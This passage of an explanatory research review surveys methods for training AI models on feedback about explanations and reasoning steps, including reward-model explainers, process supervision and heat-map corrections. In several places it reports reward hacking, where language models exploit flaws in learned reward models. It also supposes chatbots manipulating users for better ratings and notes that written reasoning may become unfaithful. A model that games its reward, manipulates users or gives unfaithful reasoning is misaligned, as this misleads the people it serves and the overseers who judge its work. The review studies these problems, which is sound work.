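These numbers are less impressive than they look. Mahmud and colleagues point out that real explanations may not be random. They also measure ambiguity by the volume of the remaining space, which is a poor guide to how differently the remaining reward functions behave. The formula does not depend on the number of features, but with 100 features, seven rankings constrain the weights in only seven directions. The remaining 1% could easily contain reward functions that differ in how they treat dogs. In the experiments, agents with linear reward functions needed 64 rankings to reach their best accuracy, and those with neural networks needed 256.

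Saliency maps, another type of explanation in the study, give the absolute value of each gradient. They show how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the reward, so even a perfect saliency map can leave 2^d possible reward functions for d features, or 1,024 when there are ten.

### Tests in five simulated domains

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated domains. They compared it with two methods that learn only from ranked trajectories, BREX for linear reward functions and TREX for neural networks. In each domain, the training data left out or confused something the agent would need to know later. The table gives the average reward agents earned in new situations, over 60 runs. Higher is better.

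| Domain | Problem with the training data | Ranked trajectories only | With ranked gradients | With ranked saliency maps | True reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water World | Water is always in the same places | −6.33 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Dog Walk | Dogs never appear alone | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Lava Land | Lava never appears | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Road navigation | Roads with good mobile reception tend to have more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
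| Coin Rush | Coins and enemies have fixed colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Feedback on gradients brought the agents close to the best possible reward in every domain except road navigation. More trajectories would not have done the same. BREX stopped improving after 128 trajectories and TREX after 1,024, because the extra ones contained nothing new. The advantage of gradients is especially clear in Lava Land, where a gradient can reveal that the agent gives lava no weight even when there is no lava in the scene, because the gradient describes what would happen if lava were there.

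In Dog Walk, saliency maps made the agent much worse than it was without any feedback on explanations. The maps correctly identified dogs as important but could not show whether dogs should raise or lower the reward. This looks like error shifting, since an agent that had neglected dogs could now give them a large weight with the wrong sign. Mahmud and colleagues conclude from the agents' accuracy in predicting rankings that feedback on any of these explanations improves on the older methods, but the rewards the agents earned in Dog Walk do not support that conclusion.

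Average rewards can also hide dangerous behaviour. With feedback on ranked gradients, agents in Dog Walk still encountered risky states (people or dogs) about 11% of the time. Their average reward was almost perfect, which is hard to reconcile with the large penalty the paper states for each encounter, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The paper used a simulated critic and describes no human participants. The critic's feedback was based on the true reward function, so the results show what correct feedback can achieve. A human critic would make mistakes, and in the linear version of REVEALE, a single wrong ranking can reduce the probability of the true reward function to zero. Mahmud and colleagues later listed guarantees for critics of varying accuracy as future work.

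A related paper, *Tell me why* (2024), which trains agents on people's preferences and explanations of individual steps, objects that REVEALE works only when people can understand the features. In Lava Land, one feature records whether there is lava. But a car that receives camera images may have no feature for "dog", so its explanations would have the same ambiguity as the heat maps of image classifiers. *Tell me why* also notes that REVEALE learns from a fixed set of trajectories, whereas its own method learns while the agent acts.

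### An experiment with people and robot scouts

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) did use real people, students who played a browser game as the commander of three simulated robot scouts. The scouts had to cross an unknown map, a 20-by-20 grid, while saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. At the start, the game told each player how important each of these four goals was, as percentages that added up to 100. The scouts did not have these percentages, so they started with a weight of 25% for each goal.

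In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the player accepted or rejected each proposal. The scouts then updated their estimate of the player's values. If the player accepted a route towards a suspicious device, for example, the scouts raised their estimate of how much the player valued investigating devices. They also assumed that the player was trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, so the program inferred the player's values from the choice of one combination over the other seven.

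Yuan and colleagues analysed 135 players, 45 in each of three groups. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a brief reason, for example that a route was among the best 1% for saving time. The third saw a fuller explanation that included a route's drawbacks and the scouts' changing estimate of the player's values. The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups.

Yuan and colleagues measured how well the scouts learned by comparing the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers also asked players to estimate the scouts' current values.

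| What players saw | Scouts' knowledge of the player's values (τ) | Players' knowledge of the scouts' estimate | Average length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | No improvement during the game | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | Better than with proposals only by the end | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | Best of the three groups from the halfway point | 32.3 minutes |

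Explaining proposed routes to the players helped the scouts themselves learn. Players who knew why a scout had proposed a route could give more useful answers. The benefit appeared within the first quarter of the game. But the learning was far from complete. If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.5 means the scouts put about 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

The scouts' learning did not differ significantly between brief and full explanations. Players who received full explanations understood the scouts better but did not teach them better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players may have had no attention to spare for the extra details, or that accepting and rejecting proposals gave them too few ways to use what they had learned. Players' trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups.

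After each round, the players rated how satisfied they were with the explanations, and the program used the ratings to choose the form and content of later explanations. Only the decisions to accept or reject a route changed the scouts' estimate of the player's values. The experiment therefore provides evidence that explanations can improve feedback on decisions, but it did not test whether correcting an explanation can correct an agent's goal.

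The results also call for caution because Yuan and colleagues excluded 13 players whose results were unusually far from the rest, which may make the outcome look more consistent than it was. In addition, the game assigned players the values they taught the scouts. People's own values may be less clear to them than four percentages on a screen, which would make them harder to teach.

### Explaining a language model's reward model

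A language model's goals during training often come from a reward model, which gives each response a single number. Developers therefore cannot see which features of a response the reward model rewards, and those features can include untruthful explanations. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a second language model to explain these scores and then use the explanations to correct the reward model.

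The explainer receives a question and two responses, and suggests features that might account for the higher score. In one example, the task was to sort a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit into predators and prey. The reward model scored one answer 5.125 and another 1.445. The explainer suggested that bullet points or labels had raised the first answer's score.

Another language model then tests the suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. Here, adding bullet points or labels raised the lower score by 1.211, and removing them reduced the higher score by 0.781. Both scores moved in the expected direction, so the explanation passed.

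He and colleagues first train the explainer to imitate explanations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They then collect several suggestions for each pair of responses, test them, and train the explainer to prefer those that pass both tests. This feedback comes from the reward model's scores, not from people. It rewards faithfulness more directly than a human critic could, because even a convincing explanation fails if the scores do not change as predicted.

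This training helped. For a reward model named FsfairX, the share of explanations that passed both tests rose from 32% to 48% with the smallest of the three explainers. The share for GPT-4o was 36%. But with every combination of explainer and reward model, more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. The tests were also fairly lenient, since any change in the right direction counted, however small.

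To find biases, He and colleagues looked for cases where the reward model disagreed with people's existing preferences. They kept the explanations that passed both tests, and another language model selected those that seemed unrelated to response quality. They found six biases in one reward model this way, including unnecessary length, polished language, repeating the user's details, and assertive wording.

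He and colleagues then took pairs of responses that people had already ranked and added one of these features to the worse response. A language model checked that the response was still worse. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to prefer the better response even when the other is longer or sounds more confident. They mixed these pairs with an equal amount of ordinary preference data. For comparison, they also trained each reward model on the same total amount of ordinary data alone.

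Each cell in the next table gives the scores before this training, after training on ordinary data, and after training that included the targeted pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether superficial features mislead the reward model, and JudgeBench tests its general ability to judge responses.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
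| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The targeted pairs reduced the biases, but ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs made a larger difference for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B but had little effect on Skywork, which was less biased to begin with. General ability fell slightly for RM-Mistral-7B and Skywork, and Skywork's score for resisting flattery fell from 79.5 to 77.1.

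Some corrections could also discourage useful behaviour. One of the six biases is a preference for precise statements of uncertainty, which can make a response seem more credible than it is. He and colleagues illustrate this with an added statement of "80–90% confidence" that has no basis. But if statements of uncertainty appear mostly in the worse responses in the training data, a reward model might learn to penalise all of them, including well-founded estimates that are valuable.

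People still influence what counts as a bias, because the method looks for disagreements between the reward model and human preferences. If people prefer responses that sound confident and the reward model also scores them highly, the method is unlikely to find that bias.

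## How are language models trained on feedback about their reasoning?

Developers train language models on human judgements mainly through preference training. People compare pairs of responses to the same question, and a reward model learns from their choices to score responses. The language model then writes many responses, which the reward model scores in place of people, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm usually also penalizes the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In a common variant, direct preference optimization, the language model trains on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

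Many responses contain a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. When a person prefers one response to another, the choice does not show whether they preferred its answer or its reasoning. The reward model has to infer this from many comparisons. If better answers usually come with better reasoning, the comparisons cannot separate the two, just as the labels in the two-feature example could not separate the lesion from the ruler.

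### Two mistakes that cancel out

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because it applies one score to everything in a response. Suppose that Mia buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9, and the question is how many she has left. A language model writes four solutions and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, converts each reward into an advantage:

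advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

| Solution | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 9 = 39 | 39 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 4 × 12 = 46, then 46 − 9 = 39 | 39 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 9 = 38 | 38 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 4 + 12 = 16, then 16 − 9 = 7 | 7 | 0 | −1 |

Solution B contains two mistakes that cancel out. It gets the same advantage as the sound solution A, so training makes "4 × 12 = 46" more likely. Solution C gets a negative advantage throughout, including for its correct multiplication.

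Rewarding only the final answer is outcome feedback, which researchers also call outcome supervision. The alternative is step-level feedback, or process supervision, where a person or program judges each step. The two kinds of feedback would label solution B as follows:

| Step in solution B | What is wrong | Outcome feedback | Step-level feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 4 boxes of 12 pencils. | Nothing | Correct | Correct |
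| 4 × 12 = 46 | Should be 48 | Correct | Incorrect |
| 46 − 9 = 39 | Should be 37 | Correct | Incorrect |

Either kind of label can train a reward model. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an outcome reward model as one that estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is right, given the question and the steps before it.

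### Measuring wrong answers and wrong reasoning separately

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. For the second measure, people checked the steps in 200 right-answer solutions from each model.

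One version of the model learned from final answers alone. Given five worked examples, it generated 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. Solution B would pass this filter, so the model would learn to imitate it. Another version learned by imitating complete human-written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as step-level feedback.

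They also trained both kinds of reward model. For the step-level one, annotators compared each of the model's solutions with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Every step from that point on counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The program then selected one either by majority vote, which picks the most common answer, or with the help of a reward model.

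| What the language model learned from | How the program selected a solution | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
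| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then scores from a step-level reward model | Step-level reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows give almost the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained on final answers reasons badly much more often. Testing only their answers would not have revealed this difference. When asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, the model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12.

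The figures for reasoning are imprecise because the raters often disagreed. For the first row, the rate is 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters found it and 31.7% if one rater is enough. For the second row, the rates are 4.8% and 18.0%. The model that learned from final answers does worse by either standard.

The bottom three rows are more surprising. Training on scores from an outcome reward model reduced wrong reasoning about as much as training on scores from a step-level one, although only the step-level model was trained on step labels. The outcome reward model's judgements of steps agreed 85% of the time with people's step labels, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the final answer, so the outcome reward model learned to check steps. They warn that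 this may not hold in other domains, where bad reasoning more often leads to a highly rated result. For example, a chatbot that manipulates its users might get better satisfaction ratings.

They also give a safety argument for step-level feedback. If a person judges each of an assistant's actions without waiting to see the results, the assistant gains nothing by changing the user's later preferences, because those changes cannot raise the score of the earlier action. The experiment did not test this argument, which also depends on the person recognizing bad actions.

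### 800,000 labelled steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Hired labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The final dataset contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

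To get more out of each label, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current step-level reward model. Each contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed. Only about 14% of the solutions they collected ended in the right answer, so people would seldom have seen a solution like B. The reward model could still learn that 4 × 12 is not 46 from other solutions.

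The step-level reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the steps. If it assigned probabilities of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.20 to the three steps of solution B, the solution would score about 0.02. A sound solution with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97 would score about 0.92.

The language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model picked the one it rated highest. The step-level reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model did clearly worse, but slightly better than a majority vote. The step-level model also did best on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

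This comparison is not quite fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which the large step-level reward model provided the labels instead of humans. They trained three kinds of reward model on identical solutions. The first kind received the large model's label for each step, the second its label for each whole solution, and the third only a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels worked better than the answer check, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to solutions like B that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The answer check would mark such a solution as correct, but the large model could mark it as wrong.

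This is good evidence that step labels produce a better reward model for mathematics, but weaker evidence about reasoning, because Lightman and colleagues graded the selected solutions only by their final answers. They also left the language model unchanged, so they did not test the effect of training it to satisfy a step-level reward model. They attribute the difference between their results and those of Uesato and colleagues to the amount of feedback. In their own data, a little step-level feedback and a lot of outcome feedback gave similar performance.

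Lightman and colleagues argue that step-level feedback is inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. This argument assumes that the written reasoning is faithful to how the model reaches its answer. But Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning may happen in its internal activations, and there is some evidence that training on the written reasoning can make it less faithful.

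### Step-level feedback in 2025 and 2026

Having people label each reasoning step is too expensive for most projects, so researchers have looked for ways to automate the labeling. In a common method, a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the final answer is correct. The label therefore measures whether the step leads to the correct answer rather than whether the step is true, so a false step such as "4 × 12 = 46" gets a good label if the model often recovers from it.

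The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against step-level reward models when it trained its reasoning model R1. Its January 2025 report lists them among the approaches that did not work and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels do not scale. Third, a language model trained against a learned reward model will exploit its flaws, and retraining the reward model takes more resources and complicates training. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek mainly used rules that checked the final answer and the format of the response. According to the report, step-level reward models are still good at choosing among finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs.

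*VeriGate* (2026) also warns that a language model can raise its score by exploiting a step-level reward model without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a study in which existing step-level reward models often failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Ordinary language models prompted to criticize each step did better than the reward models.

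Research on step-level feedback has nevertheless continued. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a checker that judges biology laboratory protocols both step by step and as a whole, and it cites similar checkers for science and medicine. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned reward model with programmed checks, such as whether a step produces the right type of output. These checks need no step labels and should be harder to exploit, but they work only for properties that someone can write down as a program. The same paper notes that it is often unclear whether an agent's individual action is correct, so researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Step-level feedback estimated this way has some of the same weaknesses as outcome feedback.

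*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a checker without step labels. The checker writes out its reasoning about a solution, predicts whether the outcome is correct, and gets a reward if the prediction is right. Checking the steps carefully usually improves the predictions, so training should encourage it. The argument relies on the validity of the steps determining the outcome, which is not true of solution B. If the label came from the final answer, a checker that found both of B's mistakes and called the solution wrong would get no reward.

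### Written criticism of explanations

Written criticism can explain what is wrong with a reasoning step, whereas a step label shows only where the error is. *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2021) presents MERCURIE, a system that uses written criticism to repair explanations.

The task was to decide whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion. For example, given that the ocean causes erosion, the conclusion that rocks become smaller is stronger if the waves are bigger and weaker if there are no waves. One model explains each case with a graph that links events with arrows marked "helps" or "hurts". A second model, the corrector, receives the graph and a written criticism of it, and produces a new graph. The criticism only has to identify a problem, such as two overlapping events, and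 the corrector has to find the solution. The cycle can repeat until there is nothing left to criticize.

People had a small part in this. Two judges examined 100 graphs and found that 70% repeated information. Because this work was tiring, Madaan and colleagues wrote a program that detects repetition and generates feedback about it. The corrected graphs for training came from another version of the graph generator, which received extra information. The corrector therefore learned from simulated feedback about one kind of fault.

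| | No graph | Original graph | Corrected graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated events per graph | – | 2.11 | 1.25 |
| Graphs with any repetition | – | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Accuracy of the decision | 82.03% | 82.53% | 83.26% |

Madaan and colleagues measured the effect on decisions by training separate classifiers with and without the text of the graphs as extra input. They report a gain of 1.2 percentage points from corrected graphs over no graphs, of which the correction itself accounts for about 0.7 points. The explanations improved more than the decisions did, but only by becoming less repetitive. A graph without repetition can still be false, and the experiment did not test whether the classifier relied on the events in the graph.

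A more recent approach turns judgements of explanations into scores that a language model can train on. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, trained reward models to rank five explanations of why one sentence does or does not follow from another. A person wrote the best explanation in each set. The other four came from templates and ranged from good to nonsensical, in an order the researchers fixed in advance.

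The main finding is that a reward model works better when it learns to rank a whole set of explanations than when it learns to score each one separately. The reward model that scored them separately gave almost the same score to everything. In one example, it gave the human-written explanation 0.51 and a sentence about penguin migration 0.48, while the ranking model gave them 0.91 and 0.13. Differences of a few hundredths are easily lost in the noise of reinforcement learning, and a language model trained on the compressed scores never settled. With the ranking scores, it settled after 1,000 steps, and errors in its explanations fell to 9%, compared with 18% when the reward model learned from pairs.

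These results may depend on how easy the templates are to recognize. Several reward models ranked the explanations perfectly, which would be surprising for explanations with real differences in quality. The input also included the correct decision, so the training could improve only the explanation.

### A reward for mentioning the right phrases

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Answer Lies Within*, rewarded decisions and explanations together. Their task was relation extraction, identifying how two things in a sentence are related. The model receives two sentences and decides whether they express the same relation. It can make mistakes by relying on a spurious feature. For instance, when one sentence gave a person's alias and another gave a company's former name, an untrained model wrongly concluded that the relation was the same because both sentences contained "known as".

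The model first summarizes both sentences, then picks out the important phrases, explains its reasoning and answers yes or no. A right answer earns 3 points for "yes" and 1 for "no", and a wrong answer loses the same amounts. If the answer is right, the model can earn more for its explanation. A program counts how many phrases from a prepared dictionary appear in the explanation and divides by its length:

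explanation score = (relation phrases + 0.4 × entity phrases) / (number of words / 5)

A 60-word explanation with four relation phrases and two entity phrases scores 4.8 / 12 = 0.4. The same phrases in 30 words would score 0.8, so the reward also encourages shorter explanations. The program calculates the score for the correct relation in each sentence and averages the two scores.

To build the dictionary, another language model extracted typical phrases from the model's own explanations of its correct answers, and the researchers added words from the relation labels. The existing labels were therefore the only human input to the training. Afterwards, human raters graded samples of 40 explanations, giving each up to 3 points for a correct and concise summary of each sentence and for reasoning that fitted the labels.

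Each cell in the next table gives the result before training, after training with the answer reward alone, and after training with both rewards. The total ratings are sums of the scores published for each type of answer.

| Language model and dataset | F1 score for decisions (%) | Total rating of explanations (out of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TACRED | 31.1 / 34.4 / 37.3 | 89 / 93 / 111 |
| Phi-4, NYT29 | 17.3 / 41.0 / 45.0 | 69 / 87 / 99 |
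| Qwen2.5-14B, TACRED | 28.8 / 32.2 / 32.6 | 85 / 87 / 104 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, NYT29 | 24.7 / 27.7 / 48.1 | 59 / 58 / 91 |

Guo and colleagues emphasize a 54% improvement in the ratings, from 59 to 91 in the last row. This is the largest increase of the four rows, and it compares the fully trained model with the untrained one. Across all four rows, explanations earned 25% more points when the model was trained with both rewards than with the answer reward alone. The explanation reward also improved decisions in every row, but by 4 points or less in three of them. The gain was larger in the fourth, where training on the answer reward alone had barely changed the model.

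The higher ratings do not show that the explanations became more faithful. The raters valued brevity and agreement with the labels, which are close to what the reward measures. The ratings also rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, in samples with equal numbers of each. Explanations of wrong answers earned 63% of the available points with the answer reward alone and 83% with both rewards, while explanations of right answers went from 72% to 86%. The samples are small, but with both rewards a reader would have found it harder to tell from the quality of an explanation whether the answer was right.

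### A reward for helping people decide

Researchers can also train a model on what people do after reading its explanations. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a short social-media post. The explanations are hints, such as "look for informal language", with examples from the post. They never include a verdict, because Shu and colleagues did not want people simply to adopt the model's conclusion.

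Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who each saw posts with hints from leading language models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, hardly better than chance. The researchers then trained a simulator to predict how likely people are to answer "AI" for a given post and hint. On new posts, it predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly, close to their estimated limit of 72.9% for a simulator that has no information about who is answering. A simulator without the hints as input reached only 60.8%, so the hints evidently affected people's decisions.

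Next, a language model, Qwen 3.6, wrote eight hints for each post and trained with GRPO on this reward:

reward = 1 + log(probability that a person decides correctly), but never less than −5

A hint that gives people a 90% chance of being right receives a reward of about 0.89. The reward falls to 0.31 at 50% and to −1.30 at 10%, so hints that mislead most people receive a large penalty. The simulator provides the probability and the post's true origin determines which decision is correct, so this stage involves no human participants.

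Another 693 people then tested the hints on new posts. Shu and colleagues compared their method with three others and adjusted the results for differences between posts and between participants.

| Source of the reward or preferences | Accuracy on human-written posts | Accuracy on AI-written posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of people's decisions | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Simulator of a language model's decisions | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
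| Whether the model's own answer was right | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% |
| A language model's preferences between hints | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |

The first two methods differ only in whose decisions the simulator learned to predict, so the gap of more than 8 points is fairly direct evidence that the human data mattered. A language model acting as a volunteer was right 76.4% of the time, so it was a poor guide to what would help real people. In the last row, an AI judge made the choices, so the result does not test ordinary preference training. The judge usually preferred hints about human-like features, even when an AI had written the post.

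Every group saw hints, so the experiment cannot show whether the best hints were better than none. People who saw the best hints were also much less accurate than the model, which classified 85.7% of test posts correctly after training on its own answers. They might have done better if they had seen only the model's verdict and followed it.

The hints may also have worked partly by implying the answer. A hint about "neatly balanced" phrases suggests an AI, and one about informal language suggests a person. In the first set of decisions, volunteers recognized 65.3% of AI-written posts when the hint pointed to AI-like features and 37.3% when it pointed to human-like ones. The model is rewarded for any wording that leads people to the right decision, whether or not it teaches them anything about the post or reports what the model relied on.

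## Do classifiers trained this way improve on both counts, or do their errors move?

Satriani and colleagues measured both counts in their study of classifiers that label people in photographs as male or female. Without any feedback on explanations, their best recent network got 74.58% of the test photographs right. To judge its explanations, they compared the highlighted part of each heat map with the outline of the person:

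overlap = 2 × (area in both) / (highlighted area + area of the person)

The score is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The uncorrected network scored 0.316, so it relied heavily on the surroundings. The researchers then tried 22 settings of CAIPI's altered copies, the right-reasons penalty and a hybrid of the two. They corrected either photographs the network was uncertain about or ones it had labelled correctly with high confidence.

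| Training | Photographs chosen for correction | Accuracy | Overlap with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on explanations | – | 74.58% | 0.316 |
| CAIPI, one altered copy of each | Uncertain | 75.42% | 0.343 |
| CAIPI, five altered copies of each | Uncertain | 71.19% | 0.229 |
| CAIPI, five altered copies of each | Confident | 66.10% | 0.502 |
| Best penalty | Confident | 72.35% | 0.356 |
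| Best-balanced hybrid | Confident | 74.85% | 0.463 |

The overlap rose in 18 of the 22 settings, but accuracy rose in only two. The setting with the best explanations had one of the lowest accuracies, and the four settings that reduced the overlap also reduced accuracy.

The two gains in accuracy are tiny. The paper reports a test set of 257 photographs, but the set may have had only 118. All seven accuracies for the baseline and CAIPI correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 118, and none does out of 257. The stated training, validation and test sets also add up to 118 fewer photographs than the full collection of 1,830. With 118 test photographs, CAIPI's best setting got 89 right and the baseline 88. With 257, the gain would be about two photographs. The hybrid's gain is less than one photograph either way, so that figure may be an average of several runs. An accuracy near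 75% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 118 photographs and 5 with 257, so most of the losses are uncertain too.

Satriani and colleagues also argue that the feedback made the classifier fairer. Women made up 53.8% of the misclassified people in the baseline and 52.0% with CAIPI's five copies of confident photographs. But this is a poor kind of fairness, because the classifier made more mistakes on both women and men. Misclassified women rose from about 13.7% of all test photographs to 17.6%, and misclassified men from 11.7% to 16.3%. The errors became more even because mistakes on men increased more.

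A program, rather than a person, gave all of this feedback. It took the outlines of people from an existing collection and treated everything outside them as irrelevant. The outlines include clothing, so the program doesn't correct a classifier that treats a skirt as evidence of a woman. The classifier may come to rely on clothing more, since CAIPI's copies change the background but not the clothes. The higher overlap therefore shows that the heat maps moved towards the person, but not that the classifier stopped relying on stereotypes. The test photographs also came from the same collection as the training ones, where the background may be a useful clue. Changing the backgrounds in the test photographs would have tested the corrections more fairly.

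### Six methods on three datasets

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six ways of correcting explanations. Two of their datasets were handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, with misleading patches added as in the earlier experiments. The third was skin-lesion photographs that already contained coloured patches. They also calculated a wrong-reason score, which measures how strongly a heat map highlights the patch. For the lesions, the last column of the table gives this score for heat maps made with input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME.

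| Method | Digits, accuracy | Clothing, accuracy | Lesions, accuracy | Lesions, wrong-reason score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 33.2 / 35.2 / 63.6 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 16.6 / 27.4 / 58.9 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 11.9 / 0.9 / 34.7 |
| Penalty using influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 17.2 / 28.5 / 58.0 |
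| Penalty of Rieger and colleagues | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 25.5 / 5.4 / 67.4 |
| HINT's reward for relevant regions | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 31.1 / 22.0 / 60.9 |
| CAIPI's altered copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 32.7 / 36.6 / 61.5 |

On the digits, every method brought the network close to the 98.8% accuracy it reaches on images without patches. The clothing images were harder. The gradient penalty recovered all the lost accuracy on them, while HINT recovered none. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that HINT's reward for using the right region was too weak to stop the network from also using the patch.

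No method improved accuracy on the lesions, and the penalty based on influence functions lowered it by 8 points. Friedrich and colleagues still count these corrections as useful because most of the heat maps improved. Their usefulness is hard to verify, though. A network that relies on the patches loses accuracy on the digit and clothing test images, but the researchers had no version of the lesion photographs without patches. Accuracy on the lesions therefore may not have reflected reliance on the patches, before or after the correction.

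The heat maps alone are not enough to answer the question, because each method mainly improved the kind of map it trained on. The penalty on Grad-CAM maps lowered the Grad-CAM score for the lesions from 35.2 to 0.9, but the LIME score only from 63.6 to 34.7. On the digits, the gradient penalty reduced the gradient score to zero, but the same network's LIME score was still 32.1. That network's test accuracy suggests that it had stopped using the patches, so its LIME score was probably too high. There is no such check for the lesions. In Friedrich and colleagues' results, 5 of the 54 scores rose, although they say that the scores fell for every method on every dataset.

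In the same comparison, the gradient penalty overcame the patches after a few dozen marked images, while the method using altered copies needed considerably more. Most methods could also repair a network that had already trained for 50 rounds on the misleading images, but Rieger and colleagues' penalty and the one based on influence functions could not.

Friedrich and colleagues then replaced the correct masks with arbitrary ones, which should have made the feedback useless. For most methods, the gains largely disappeared. But Rieger and colleagues' penalty still raised accuracy by 17.8 points on the digits, compared with 18.2 with correct masks, and by 12.2 points on the clothing, compared with 18.4. Most of its benefit evidently didn't depend on the masks being correct.

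### Human attention maps and random ones

Researchers had found the same problem two years earlier in visual question answering, where a model receives a picture and a question about it. Such models often ignore the picture. They say bananas are yellow even when the picture shows green ones, because "yellow" was the usual answer in training. A dataset called VQA-CP exposes this problem by making different answers common in the training and test data. When the question is which sport a picture shows, the most common answer might be tennis in the training data and volleyball in the test data.

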